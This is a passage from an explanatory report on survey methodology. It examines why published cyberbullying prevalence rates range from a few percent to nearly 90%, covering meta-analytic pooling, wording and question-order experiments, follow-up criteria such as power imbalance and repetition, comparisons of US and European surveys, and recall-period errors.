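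Selkie and colleagues also scored the studies for quality, presumably hoping that better studies would agree more closely. Other reviewers who scored quality still found wide ranges. In the EU review of representative samples, *Cyberbullying and Associated Factors in Member Countries of the European Union*, six of the seven studies scored 9 out of 10 and the seventh scored 7, yet their rates ranged from 2.8% to 31.5%. Casaña Mohedo, Murillo-Llorente and colleagues (2026), in *Study of the Relationship Between Cyberbullying and Mental Health in Adolescents*, selected 42 studies that they described as high-quality, with rates from 2.1% to 88.0%. A quality checklist typically covers criteria such as sampling and whether the questionnaire has been validated. A study can meet all of them and still count anyone who ever received an insult as a victim. In 30 of the 56 meta-analyses that Kasturiratna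 and colleagues collected, the reviewers had not appraised the quality of the underlying studies at all.

The range also depends on which studies a reviewer includes. Zhu and colleagues covered 2015 to 2019, and the lowest victimisation rate they found was 13.99%. Olweus's 4.5% would have been far below that.

Several reviewers have nevertheless published a single central figure.

| Review | What it combined | Central figure |
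|---|---|---|
| EU review | National samples in the EU | 9.62% (pooled average) |
| Modecki and colleagues | Studies that measured both online and offline bullying | 15% (pooled average) |
| Casaña Mohedo and colleagues | 27 figures from studies of mental health | 19.1% (median) |
| *Prevalence and Effect of Cyberbullying on Children and Young People* | Studies of cyberbullying and social media | 23.0% (median) |

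According to Teacher magazine's *Bullying*, the 15% comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Modecki and colleagues and counts both victims and perpetrators. The other three figures are closer to victimisation rates, but the highest is still well over twice the lowest.

### What a pooled average means

Pooling studies that measure the same thing gives an average more precise than any single result, because their chance errors partly cancel. If the studies measure different things, the average also depends on how many of each kind are included.

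In the invented class from the first section, 6% of pupils were victims under a strict definition and 30% under a broad one. If one study uses each definition, the simple average of their results is 18%. With three strict studies and one broad one, it is 12%, and with three broad and one strict, it is 24%. The average changes even though the pupils' experiences are the same, and only the 6% and 30% figures match a definition that a researcher used. Averages of chatbot harm surveys will have the same problem until the surveys share a time window and a cut-off.

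Including a very large survey does little to correct the average. Reviewers usually use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate differs from study to study. Each study gets a weight of 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is the variance due to chance in that study's estimate and *τ* is the typical spread of true rates between studies. Suppose *τ* is 10 percentage points, so that *τ*² is 100. A survey of 1,000 pupils with a rate of 20% has a *v* of about 1.6, while *v* is practically zero for Olweus's 450,490 pupils. The weights are 1/101.6 and 1/100, so his survey would count for less than 2% more than the small one. This is sensible if the studies are a fair sample of different populations. But if they differ because some researchers used loose definitions, the model gives those researchers' studies nearly as much weight as the stricter ones.

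The EU review's pooled figure is 9.62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.74% to 11.50%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range where a given country's rate is likely to be, so a reader could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement among the estimates. Of the 14 countries whose rates the review singles out in its text, only Norway and the UK are inside the interval. Italy and Portugal are at 2.8%, several countries are at about 5%, and Poland is at 31.5%.

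A better guide is I², the estimated share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. To calculate it, reviewers square each result's distance from the pooled value, weight it by the study's precision, and add up these weighted squares to get *Q*. If all *k* results reflected one true rate, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. I² is then (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q*. In the EU review it was 97.2%, so *Q* was about 36 times what chance alone would produce. Large samples raise I² even when the differences are small in practice, because they reduce the variation due to chance, but the gap between Italy and Poland is not small.

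Some reviewers decided against pooling. Bilsbury (2015) reviewed 45 Canadian studies in *A systematic review of the prevalence of cyberbullying in Canada* and gave no summary estimate, because the studies differed too much, rates varied by region, and much of the data was old or biased. Zhu and colleagues avoided a meta-analysis partly because concepts, questionnaires and recall periods were inconsistent. They still concluded that cyberbullying had increased significantly over the five years they reviewed, which is hard to justify because the figures for different years came from different researchers using different questionnaires. Shahrour and Ibrahim state the general rule that estimates made for different measurement questions should not be pooled or compared as though their thresholds and recall windows were equivalent.

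Casaña Mohedo and colleagues, by contrast, called their median of 19.1% the most accurate reflection of the current global prevalence of cyberbullying. An outlier of 88% does not pull up a median as it would a mean. But the median of 27 figures is the fourteenth in order of size, so it depends on the mix of studies as much as a mean does. It also gives a small local study the same weight as a national one.

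The review used an unusual mix of studies for estimating a global rate. Because the reviewers were studying mental health, they accepted only studies that reported mental health outcomes. Some of those studies covered particular groups, such as autistic young people, whose rates were between 64.1% and 68.9%. The reviewers attribute some of the variation to studies that combined victims with aggressors. They also give inconsistent maximums for adolescents in general, 63.7% in Italy in one passage and 88.0% in Saudi Arabia in another. The 19.1% fairly describes the middle of the reviewed estimates, but it would be a mistake to apply it to all the world's teenagers.

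### What moderator analysis recovered

Reviewers can use a moderator analysis to try to explain the differences between studies instead of averaging them. They code features of each study, such as its recall window or whether it gave a definition, and check whether studies with a given feature have higher or lower rates.

Modecki and colleagues did this with 80 studies that had measured cyberbullying and traditional bullying in the same adolescents. Several features of measurement explained part of the variation in rates, which supports Peter Smith's explanation statistically. Because the same adolescents were measured for both kinds of bullying, the two rates can be soundly compared, as in Olweus's work. The rates were 35% for traditional bullying and 15% for cyberbullying, and adolescents involved in one were often involved in the other. Bilsbury likewise concluded that cyberbullying is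 less common than any form of offline bullying and that few young people experience it frequently.

Olweus was therefore right that traditional bullying is more common than cyberbullying, at least for most of the places and years these reviewers covered. One exception is a Taiwanese study, cited by Casaña Mohedo and colleagues, that reported rates of 29.6% for cyberbullying and 13.3% for traditional bullying. The size of the gap is also unsettled. Pupils in Olweus's American sample reported verbal bullying alone about four times as often as cyberbullying, while Modecki and colleagues found traditional bullying of all kinds only a little more than twice as common as cyberbullying.

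In Bilsbury's review, unrepresentative samples, long recall periods and the confusion of bullying with aggression all inflated estimates. Measures with several items also gave higher rates. So did well-elaborated definitions, which is surprising because definitions are meant to exclude things. A long explanation of what cyberbullying can look like may remind pupils of incidents they had forgotten or had not thought of as bullying. Whether a survey gave a definition is therefore a poor predictor of whether its rate will be low, and the definition may not be the part of Olweus's method that lowered his rate most.

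The EU reviewers had too few studies to attempt a moderator analysis, but their data include a suggestive case from Finland, where the rate was 11% in 2009, 5% in 2010 and 12% in 2015. The first and last figures come from a Finnish health survey and the middle one from EU Kids Online. It is much more likely that the two surveys measured different things than that cyberbullying in Finland halved in a year and then more than doubled. The reviewers judged the definitions and time frames in their studies to be identical or very similar, so the cause may be a smaller difference in wording or procedure.

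In *Bullying in the digital age*, a large meta-analysis, Kowalski and colleagues (2014) pooled associations between cyberbullying and other variables, not estimates of prevalence. They found that stress and suicidal ideation had some of the strongest associations with being a victim. Their moderator analyses also concerned the strength of associations, so they do not show how many young people experience cyberbullying.

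Even a large moderator analysis has trouble separating causes, because certain study features tend to occur together. A researcher who asks about a whole lifetime may also use a long behaviour list, count a single "yes" as cyberbullying and recruit pupils from a few willing schools. If such studies have high rates, the analysis can show that this combination matters, but not which features are responsible. Researchers need split-form experiments to separate their effects.

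## Experiments on the wording of bullying questions

In 2010, the American researchers Ybarra, Boyd and colleagues ran two split-form experiments to find out how much the wording of a bullying question matters (*Defining and Measuring Cyberbullying Within the Larger Context of Bullying Victimization*, 2012). They recruited about 1,200 people aged 6 to 17 for each survey from an online panel of 30,000 members. Children under 10 answered with a parent. Such a panel may not give an accurate national rate, but that matters less for comparing randomly assigned forms.

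### Testing a word and a definition

The January survey (study 1) had four forms. One gave respondents a definition of bullying and used the word "bully", one gave only the definition, one used only the word, and one had neither.

The definition closely followed Olweus's criteria. It described bullying as acts that happen more than once, over more than one day, and "between people of different power or strength". It excluded fights and teasing between young people of about the same strength. The question was "how often have others bullied you by doing or saying the following things" on the forms with the word, and "how often have others done or said the following things to you" on the forms without it. All the questions covered the past 12 months.

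"The following things" were the same seven experiences on every form, including hitting, threats, name-calling, exclusion from a group and rumours. The researchers then asked anyone who reported at least one of them how often it had happened in person, by phone, by text message and online.

In May (study 2), the researchers dropped the list of experiences and asked directly where the bullying happened. They also replaced the form that had neither the word nor the definition with one that used "harassment" alongside "bully". The table gives the share of respondents who reported online bullying.

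| Form | Study 1, monthly or more | Study 1, at least once | Study 2, monthly or more | Study 2, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and "bully" | 7% | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Definition only | 7% | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| "Bully" only | 4% | 14% | 8% | 20% |
| Neither | 12% | 26% | not used | not used |
| Definition, "bully" and "harassment" | not used | not used | 9% | 21% |

In study 1, the word lowered the rates and the definition hardly changed them. This is clearest in the "at least once" column, where the two forms with the word average 15% and the two without it average 25%. The two forms with the definition average 20%, as do the two without it. The monthly figures show the same pattern but are less reliable because each group had fewer than 300 people, so the 4% is about 11 young people and the 12% is about 34.

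Ybarra and colleagues suggest that the definition may have had so little effect because respondents skipped it or kept to the idea of bullying they already had. In a much larger experiment with 17,301 pupils at 119 American high schools, Huang and Cornell (2015, *Impact of Definition and Question Order on the Prevalence of Bullying Victimization*) likewise found that including a definition had no effect on prevalence. In Olweus's questionnaire, too, the word "bullied" and the cut-off probably lowered the rates more than the definition did.

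Adding "harassment" also made little difference. Researchers often treat harassment and bullying as separate things, but these respondents apparently did not.

### Why one form gave both 7% and 25%

The results from the definition-only form don't fit this account. On that form, the share reporting monthly online bullying rose from 7% in January to 25% in May, and the share reporting monthly bullying of any kind rose from 27% to 55%.

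A gap of 18 points between two groups of nearly 290 people is far too large to be due to chance. A real increase in bullying between January and May can't explain it either, because the form with both the definition and the word gave 7% both times. The researchers had also simplified the definition slightly, replacing "are repeated" with "more than once" and "happen over time" with "more than just 1 day", but they made the same change on the form that stayed at 7%.

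That leaves the missing list as the most likely cause. In January, the definition-only form included a list of seven acts. In May it had neither the list nor the word "bully", so respondents had only the definition to tell them what the question was about. If many of them skimmed it, they may have answered as if asked whether anyone had been mean to them. On the other forms, the word "bully" would have kept the question narrower even for someone who read nothing else.

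This explanation is a guess, since Ybarra and colleagues do not explain the jump and no form in study 2 kept the list. Testing it would take an experiment that varied the list and the word independently. If it is right, a behaviour list does not always raise a rate, because it can limit what respondents count when the question would otherwise be vague.

The odd 25% result affects two of the paper's conclusions. Ybarra and colleagues report that forms without the word "bully" give similar rates whether or not they include a definition. Only study 1 supports this, because study 2 had just one such form. They also report that an average of 10% of young people experienced online bullying at least monthly. This is roughly the simple average of the eight monthly figures in the table, and it would be just under 8% without the 25%.

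### Follow-up questions

In study 2, anyone who reported bullying of any kind got three more questions, one for each of the features that the researchers took from Olweus:

- "Was it by someone who had more power or strength than you?"
- "Was it repeated, so that it happened again and again?"
- "Did it happen over a long period?" (The researchers explained that this meant more than a week or so.)

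The percentages in the next table are shares of all respondents and cover bullying in any form, online or offline. The last column gives the positive predictive value of a report of monthly bullying, with a true case defined as one in which the bully had more power.

| Form in study 2 | Monthly or more | Monthly, by someone with more power | Monthly, meeting all three criteria | Positive predictive value |
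|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and "bully" | 22% | 14% | 9% | 59% |
| Definition only | 55% | 22% | 11% | 47% |
| "Bully" only | 25% | 17% | 10% | 65% |
| Definition, "bully" and "harassment" | 25% | 16% | 11% | 61% |

The forms' initial estimates ranged from 22% to 55%, but after the three follow-up questions they all fell between 9% and 11%. Nearly all the extra reports on the definition-only form therefore came from young people whose answers showed that at least one criterion was missing.

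For example, on the form with the definition and the word, 36 of the 61 people who reported monthly bullying (59%) said the bully had more power. These are raw counts, while the other columns are weighted to match the young online population, so dividing one column by another gives slightly different results.

Ybarra and colleagues also calculated the predictive value under a stricter definition, in which a true case had to meet all three criteria. It was then only 17% to 22%, partly because the calculation included everyone who reported any bullying in the past year, even a single incident.

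To save space, the researchers suggest asking only about power and treating "monthly or more often" as proof of repetition and duration. Their own data give a reason for caution. Across the four forms, 203 respondents reported monthly bullying by someone with more power, but only 118 of them also said "yes" to both of the other questions. The other 85 denied that it was repeated, that it lasted, or both. Some may have misread a question. Others may have had separate incidents with different people and not seen them as one continuing problem.

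When bullying happens online, respondents also have to decide whether one picture that classmates keep sharing counts as bullying that happened "again and again". Ybarra and colleagues think it does not, because nobody would call a rumour on a bathroom wall repeated just because many people read it. The person in the picture might well consider the bullying repeated.

In 2015, the US Department of Education's statistics centre, NCES, tested similar questions on a national sample. It gave half the respondents to its School Crime Supplement the usual questions and the other half a version that also asked about repetition and power imbalance. Child Trends' *Newest data show bullying is down, but challenges remain* (2017) reports three rates for pupils aged 12 to 18: 21% with the usual list of behaviours, 8% when pupils read a definition of bullying and said whether it had happened to them, and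 4.5% when they had to report a behaviour on the list and then confirm both repetition and a power imbalance.

Follow-up questions don't always remove so many cases. In the 2016–17 school year, 20.7% of pupils reported being bullied at school, according to NCES's *Percentage of students ages 12 through 18 who reported being bullied*. Of these, 67%, or about 14% of all pupils, reported both repetition and a power imbalance. Bullying that met these criteria is unlikely to have tripled in two years while the broad rate stayed the same. More likely, the follow-up questions differed or the researchers combined the answers differently. Follow-up questions therefore need testing as much as the questions they are meant to correct.

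### Whether the criteria identify the young people worst affected

Follow-up questions make rates agree, but agreement would be a poor reason to use them if they excluded people at random. In *Differentiating youth who are bullied from other victims of peer-aggression*, Ybarra, Espelage and Mitchell (2014) used two other surveys to examine what kinds of experience the criteria leave out.

In the 2008 survey, 1,150 people aged 12 to 17 answered a behaviour list about online aggression and a definition-based question about bullying. The list covered rude comments, rumours, threats, humiliating pictures or videos, and removal from a contact list by someone who was angry. Of these respondents, 53% reported neither aggression nor bullying online, 30% reported only general aggression, 16% reported both, and 1% reported only cyberbullying. The behaviour list alone would have given a rate of 46%,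 and the bullying question alone 17%. The same young people answered both, so a difference in samples can't explain the gap.

The other survey, from 2010 and 2011, asked 3,777 respondents aged 13 to 18 how often someone had "bullied or harassed" them, online or offline. Sixty percent reported at least one incident in the past year. Using the word "bullied" therefore does not guarantee a low rate, at least when the question also includes "harassed" and a single incident counts. The researchers sorted these respondents by power, repetition and frequency, and asked how the bullying had affected them.

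| Experience in the past year | Share of all respondents | Interfered with school work | Very or extremely upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, once or a few times | 22% | 6% | 21% |
| More powerful bully, once or a few times | 8% | 10% | 36% |
| Equal power, repeated but less than monthly | 2% | 14% | 48% |
| Equal power, monthly or more | 11% | 26% | 31% |
| More powerful bully, repeated but less than monthly | 3% | 40% | 60% |
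| More powerful bully, monthly or more | 15% | 50% | 65% |

The last two columns are shares of the young people in each row. Interference with school work rose from 6% to 50% as the criteria of power imbalance and frequency were added, so the criteria identify a much worse affected group. The survey can't show that a power imbalance causes the extra harm, because it measured power as the respondent saw it, and someone whose school work has suffered may be more likely to see the bully as powerful.

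The narrow definition also leaves out many people who were harmed. The two bottom rows, which come closest to bullying in Olweus's sense, make up 18% of the sample. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of interference shows that nearly four in ten of the young people whose school work suffered are in the other rows. A researcher estimating how many pupils need help with school work would miss them by counting only strict cases.

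A frequency cut-off has a similar drawback. Among those who reported repeated bullying by someone with more power, 21% said it happened less than once a month. They would not have counted as bullied under Olweus's questionnaire.

The 2015 federal experiment gives less support for the criteria. Cidade's dissertation, *DEFINING BULLYING*, found that the new, stricter federal definition lowered the estimate but did not improve models predicting which pupils become victims.

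### Asking the same pupils both ways

The alternative to a split-form experiment is to give everyone both kinds of question. Sjögren, Bjereld and colleagues did this in *Prevalence Rates of Bullying* (2024), surveying Swedish pupils every year from fourth grade, when they were about ten and a half, to eighth grade. Between 1,469 and 1,715 pupils took part each year. Most were the same children, though some left and others joined. The survey covered school bullying in general, not just cyberbullying.

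The pupils first reported how often in the past three months students "who are stronger, more popular, or more powerful" had done each of 11 acts to them. One item was "Teased me or called me mean names in a way that bothered me". The introduction to the list never used the word "bullying". At the end of the survey, the pupils read Olweus's definition of bullying and answered the question "How often have you been bullied in school in the past couple of months?"

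| How the researchers counted victims | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List: one act, 2–3 times a month | 38.7% | 39.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| List: two acts, 2–3 times a month | 24.7% | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% | 24.5% |
| Definition: 2–3 times a month | 9.7% | 10% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| List: one act, weekly | 20.4% | 22.8% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
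| List: two acts, weekly | 11.4% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Definition: weekly | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

(Each frequency is a minimum.)

A researcher could report a victimisation rate of 5.3% or 38.7% for the same fourth graders. Even at the same frequency cutoff, the list gave about two to six times as many victims as the definition. Reports of bullying others also differed. In eighth grade, 4% of pupils said they had taken part in bullying at least two or three times a month, but 17% admitted doing at least one of the listed acts that often to someone weaker or less popular.

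Wording also affected the trend across grades. The share of weekly victims fell by about a third between fourth and eighth grade when pupils were asked using the definition, but stayed roughly level when they were asked using the list. Older pupils may be less willing to call themselves bullied, or may have a stricter idea of what bullying is. Either way, a school that used only the definition-based question could have credited its anti-bullying programme with a decline that did not appear in answers to the list.

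In fourth grade, about 38 pupils met the cut-off of two or three times a month only on the list for every one who met it only under the definition. More than nine in ten of the pupils who called themselves bullied also reported an act on the list. Ybarra, Espelage and Mitchell found the same pattern online.

Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere. *Prevalence and factors associated with bullying phenomenon among pre-adolescents* reports a rate of 10.7% in Palermo from a single question and 34.8% from a longer questionnaire. For pupils in Missouri, the University of Missouri–St. Louis reports rates ranging from 17% when they were asked a general question to 47% when they were asked about specific acts. Its range for cyberbullying is 6% to 20%. More than a third of the Missouri pupils said that nobody had bullied them and then reported at least one bullying-related act, according to McCuddy,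 Green and Esbensen (2019).

Conversely, 12% of the Missouri pupils who said they had experienced cyberbullying reported none of the listed acts. Some may have answered carelessly, but a list can also leave out what happened to someone. New apps and new kinds of abuse make this more likely as a list ages.

Two lists can also differ from each other. Fluck (2018), in *Investigating the Comparability of Two Multi-Item-Scales for Cyber Bullying Measurement*, gave 578 German pupils one list of acts, such as threats and rumours, and another of media, such as text messages and websites. The underlying scores correlated almost perfectly, and Fluck concluded that studies using either kind of list are comparable. That is reasonable for studies of who is most at risk, but the two lists may still give different prevalence estimates, because one could produce consistently higher scores without changing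 how pupils rank.

### The order of the questions

The Swedish pupils always answered the list before the definition-based question. Sjögren and colleagues chose this order so that the word "bullying" would not influence answers to the list. But going through 11 specific acts may have reminded pupils of incidents they then counted as bullying, which would have raised the definition-based rates.

Huang and Cornell's experiment found a large order effect among high-school pupils. Some pupils answered specific questions, such as whether they had "been verbally bullied at school", before a general question about whether they had "been bullied at school". Others answered the general question first. Asking the specific questions first raised reported victimisation rates by 29% to 76% in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 35%. A companion paper, *Question Order Affects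 the Measurement of Bullying Victimization Among Middle School Students* (2015), reports an order effect among younger pupils too.

The specific questions may have helped pupils remember incidents. Pupils who had just denied being bullied may also have said "no" to the questions that followed to stay consistent. Both orders used the word "bullied", so avoiding the label can't explain the difference.

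Ybarra and colleagues found no significant effect of order in a third survey, but left its results out of their paper for lack of space. Because they don't report the size of the difference or its margin of error, this is weak evidence against Huang and Cornell's result. Sjögren and colleagues also cite a study in which 38% of pupils reported bullying in answer to a general question, and 63% then reported at least one specific act. Everyone answered in the same order, so we can't tell how much of this large gap was due to order.

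### Under-reporting or over-counting

The gap between definition-based questions and behaviour lists could come from under-reporting, if the stigma of the label deters victims from reporting, or from over-counting, if the lists include quarrels and rough play. Sjögren and colleagues lean towards the list, while Ybarra and colleagues recommend using the word "bully" in English-language surveys and then asking about power.

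The follow-up answers in study 2 fit the over-counting explanation better. If the word had put off many young people who met all three criteria, the share identified as meeting them should have been noticeably higher on the form without it. That share was 11%, compared with 9% to 11% on the other forms.

The result is less clear when only frequency and power count. By that standard, 22% of people given the form without the word were classed as victims, against 14% to 17% of those given the forms with it. Some of the extra people may have been real victims who disliked the label. How many depends on whether one believes their report that it happened every month or their later answers that it was not repeated or did not last.

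Sjögren and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of over-counting. Their list asked only about acts by someone stronger, more popular or more powerful, so quarrels between equals should not have counted. However, this condition was in the introduction to the list, and pupils who skip a definition may skip an introduction too. Asking about power after each "yes", as Ybarra and colleagues did after their main question, makes the condition harder to miss.

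A long list also gives respondents more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that 2% of pupils who have not experienced an act tick it by accident, and that these mistakes are independent. With 11 acts, about 20% of pupils who had experienced none of them would tick at least one (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20), but only about 2% would tick two or more. In the Swedish data, requiring two acts lowered the fourth-grade rate from 38.7% to 24.7%, which is still two and a half times the definition-based rate. Independent mistakes like these therefore can't explain most of the gap, though pupils who tick boxes at random could explain more of it.

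Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each explains will vary with the age of the respondents and the act in question. Everyone in these experiments judged their own case, even in the follow-up questions. Ybarra and colleagues acknowledge that reports from observers would be a stronger standard. Follow-up questions are also put only to people who first said "yes", so they can identify false positives but not victims who said "no". To find those victims, researchers would have to ask some of the people who said "no" about specific acts, power and repetition too. The same holds for chatbot users who deny that a chatbot has ever "manipulated" them.

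## National surveys that disagree, and the effect of the recall window

Only the wording changes in a split-form experiment, but published national surveys also differ in their recall windows, cut-offs, bases and samples. Anyone comparing two of them has to work out which difference matters. The web dashboard *Cyberbullying in U.S. Youth* shows side by side that 16% of American high-school students were "electronically bullied" and that 46% of teenagers were "ever cyberbullied". Other national figures for Americans of about the same age range from 4% to nearly 90%.

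### Five surveys of similar young people

The 16% comes from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives to a national sample of high-school students every two years. Before the bullying questions, CDC's *2025 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey* defines bullying as students teasing, threatening or hurting another student "over and over again", and excludes arguments and friendly teasing between students of about the same strength. Students then report whether, in the past 12 months, they have been bullied on school property and whether they have been electronically bullied.

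The School Crime Supplement is part of a national household survey on crime. NCES's *Student Bullying* (2024) reports that in 2021–22, about 19% of students aged 12 to 18 said they were bullied during school, and 22% of those students said it happened online or by text. Because the 22% counts only bullied students, its base is much smaller than those of the other surveys' figures, and it equals about 4% of all students.

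Pew's 46% comes from a 2022 web survey of 1,316 teenagers, each paired with a parent (Pew Research Center, *Teens and Cyberbullying 2022*, 2022). The polling firm Ipsos recruited them from its standing panel. Pew gave the teenagers a list of six behaviours, including offensive name-calling, spreading false rumours and sending explicit images they hadn't asked for.

Swif's *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026) reports that Hinduja and Patchin's Cyberbullying Research Center surveyed 3,466 students in 2025 and gave results for two recall windows. The European figure is from Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC), the survey with two frequency cut-offs discussed in the first section.

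| Survey | Question | Window | Cut-off | Ages and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRBS, 2023 | After a definition: "have you ever been electronically bullied?" | 12 months | One "yes" | High-school students, mostly 14 to 18, sampled through schools | 16% |
| School Crime Supplement, 2021–22 | Whether other students bullied them during school and, if so, whether it happened online or by text | School year | Any report | 12 to 18, sampled through households | About 4% |
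| Pew, 2022 | Which of six listed things had happened to them online or on their phone | Ever | Any one item | 13 to 17, from a national panel | 46% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2025 | Whether they had experienced cyberbullying, which the center defines as repeated and intentional | Ever, and the last 30 days | Any report (ever) | 13 to 17, national sample of students | 58% ever, 33% in 30 days |
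| HBSC, 2021–22 | How often they had experienced cyberbullying | Past couple of months | Once or twice | 11, 13 and 15, sampled through schools in 44 countries and regions | 15% |

### What explains each gap

For the same experience in the same people, the true rate can't be lower over a longer recall window. When the survey with the shorter window gives the higher figure, something other than the window must explain the difference.

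**YRBS and the School Crime Supplement (16% and 4%).** The most likely cause of this gap is a filter question. The two surveys nearly agree about bullying at school. In the supplement, 16% of high-school students reported it in 2021–22, according to IES, the federal institute that includes NCES. In the YRBS, the figure was 15% in 2021 and 19% in 2023, according to CDC's *2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results*. The surveys differ only on online bullying. The supplement asks about it only after a student has reported being bullied "during school", whereas the YRBS asks everyone. A girl whose classmates attack her in a group chat every evening may truthfully say that nobody bullied her during school, and so never be asked about the chat.

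The filter is also most likely to exclude students who were bullied only online, so the supplement measures that kind of bullying poorly. NCES's *Table 7* puts the online-only group at 7.9% of bullied students, or about 1.5% of all students.

YRBS reports a cyberbullying rate of 16% over a year, while the Cyberbullying Research Center reports 33% over 30 days. The recall window can't explain this gap, since the shorter window gave twice the rate. The center's sample is a little younger, and younger students report more bullying (26% in middle schools and 16% in high schools, according to IES). But even if a third of the center's sample were in middle school and cyberbullying were more common there in the same proportion, adjusting for age would raise the YRBS figure only to about 19%.

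The remaining differences are in the questions and the recruitment. The YRBS definition covers only bullying by other students and excludes quarrels between equals. Its question about online bullying is the 27th in a long questionnaire on topics such as seat belts, drinking and diet, and it comes right after the question about bullying on school property. Students may still be thinking of school when they answer it. The center's respondents answered a survey about bullying, which gave them more reason to think of online incidents. These differences probably matter more than the samples, but nobody has randomly assigned students to the two questionnaires to test this.

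**YRBS and Pew (16% and 46%).** Pew's longer window and its wording both raise its figure relative to the YRBS, and the center's two figures give a rough way to separate these effects. The center's lifetime rate is 1.8 times its 30-day rate. Extending a window to a lifetime should raise a rate less from 12 months than from 30 days, so a lifetime window would bring the YRBS figure to at most about 28% for similar students. Most of the remaining 18 points probably come from Pew's list of behaviours. On that list, 32% of teenagers reported name-calling. The list also included constant questions about the teenager's whereabouts from someone other than a parent, which few students would call bullying after reading the YRBS definition.

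Pew found that 46% of 13- to 17-year-olds had been cyberbullied at some point in their lives, while the Cyberbullying Research Center found 58%. Timing could account for most of the difference, because the center's own lifetime rate was about 46% in 2021. The match between that rate and Pew's is partly luck, since a definition-based question and a list of behaviours would not normally give the same result.

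**The center's 58% and its researchers' figure of nearly 90%.** In another national study, Hinduja and Patchin (2025) asked teenagers about many specific kinds of cyberbullying. *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids* (Galoustian, 2025) reports that nearly 90% had experienced at least one. The most common were hurtful comments (56%), exclusion (53%) and rumours (53%). The 58% already covers a teenager's lifetime, so a longer recall window can't explain the higher figure. The most plausible reasons are the length and breadth of the list. A teenager left out of a group chat would be counted even if they had never thought of it as cyberbullying.

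The similar figures from the American YRBS (16%) and the European HBSC (15%) aren't evidence that teenagers in the two places have the same experience, although Swif presents both as a one-in-six rate. The YRBS covers twelve months and HBSC covers about two, and HBSC pupils are several years younger on average. Over a full year, the HBSC figure would be higher than 15%, though how much higher depends on how many new pupils become victims each month.

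### How a survey reached 72%

For years the best-known high estimate of cyberbullying prevalence was 72%, from Juvonen and Gross's *Extending the School Grounds?* (2008). It matches the top of the range in Selkie and colleagues' review of American studies. Juvonen and Gross recruited 1,454 people aged 12 to 17 through a popular website for teenagers in 2005. The volunteers, about three-quarters of them girls, answered anonymously online.

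The questionnaire asked about "mean things", defined as anything someone does that upsets or offends someone else, and avoided the word "bullying". One incident in the past year was enough to count, so a single sarcastic comment about a haircut would qualify if it offended someone.

The New Hampshire researchers' telephone survey took place in the same year as the survey that found 72% and covered similar ages, but only 9% of its young internet users reported online harassment. Both surveys asked about the past year, so the recall window explains none of the difference. The wording must explain much of it. The telephone questions were about worry, threats and embarrassment, and about three times as many respondents admitted making rude comments online as reported harassment.

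The sample probably raised the figure too. Teenagers who spend time on a social website have more chances to meet unpleasant people online than those who go online once a month, and self-selection may have added to the effect. It is unclear how much the sample contributed, because nobody gave the "mean things" question to a random sample that year. But Hinduja and Patchin's result of nearly 90% suggests that a broad enough set of questions can produce a very high rate without volunteers from a website.

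The recall window doesn't explain the gap with the telephone survey, but it matters in a comparison with HBSC. Juvonen and Gross also reported that 41% of the teenagers had one to three incidents in the year, 13% had four to six and 19% had seven or more. If these groups averaged two, five and ten incidents, spread randomly over the year, the chance of at least one incident in a given two months would be 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 31% for the first group, 60% for the second and 84% for the third. Weighting these by group size gives about 36% of the sample, so on these assumptions a two-month window would have halved the headline figure.

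Counting only teenagers with at least seven incidents would have lowered the estimate further, to 19%, which is close to the YRBS figure even though the survey's question is far broader.

### Forgetting and misdating

These calculations assume that respondents remembered everything and dated it correctly. Researchers can test that assumption when they have records to check answers against. In a 1965 study of American hospital patients, Cannell, Fisher and Bakker interviewed people whose stays they already knew about. Respondents failed to report about 3% of stays that had ended within the previous ten weeks, but about 42% of those that had ended roughly a year earlier. Some in the second group may have remembered the stay but placed it just outside the 12-month window, which would also have left it unreported. If people fail to report hospital stays, they will surely fail to report many unpleasant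 messages.

Telescoping adds events to the count, because respondents report some from before the window as if they fell inside it. Neter and Waksberg measured this error in *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews* (1964), in which interviewers asked American homeowners about repairs and alterations. In an unbounded interview, the homeowner reported the jobs done in the past month. In a bounded interview, an earlier visit marked the start of the window, as in the Ethiopian food experiment, and the interviewer could also remind the homeowner of the jobs already reported.

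Homeowners in the unbounded interviews reported roughly 40% more jobs and 55% more spending for the month. The increase in spending was larger because homeowners were more likely to include an earlier job by mistake if it was expensive. Neter and Waksberg also found that people forgot more of the small jobs when the recall period was longer.

The pattern found for home repairs probably carries over to bullying, though the 40% shouldn't be used as a correction factor. A teenager asked about the past 12 months will tend to forget minor insults and may include a humiliating photo from 14 months ago. These errors partly cancel in the total, but both make the mix of incidents look more severe than it really was that year.

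Forgetting also affects some victims' answers more than others. A pupil who was insulted every month but remembers only the last two insults will still correctly answer "yes" to a question about the past year, while a pupil who was insulted once, ten months ago, and forgot it will answer "no". A yes-or-no question therefore mostly misses people with one or two minor incidents, while a question about frequency can also misclassify people with many.

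None of the five surveys in the table bounds its bullying questions with an earlier interview on the same subject. This requires interviewing the same young people twice, which costs much more and gives some of them time to move or drop out. A cheaper method is to start the window at an event that people remember. In 1983 Loftus and Marburger found that people reported fewer crimes when asked about the period since the eruption of Mount St. Helens, about six months earlier, than when asked about the last six months. The start of the school year, which the School Crime Supplement uses, may help students in the same way. *Has the COVID-19 Pandemic Affected Cyberbullying and Cybervictimization Prevalence* (Sorrentino, Sulla and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese survey that asked about classmates' behaviour "since January 2020", when the pandemic began to disrupt schools. Instagram later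 tried adding a response option for older events.

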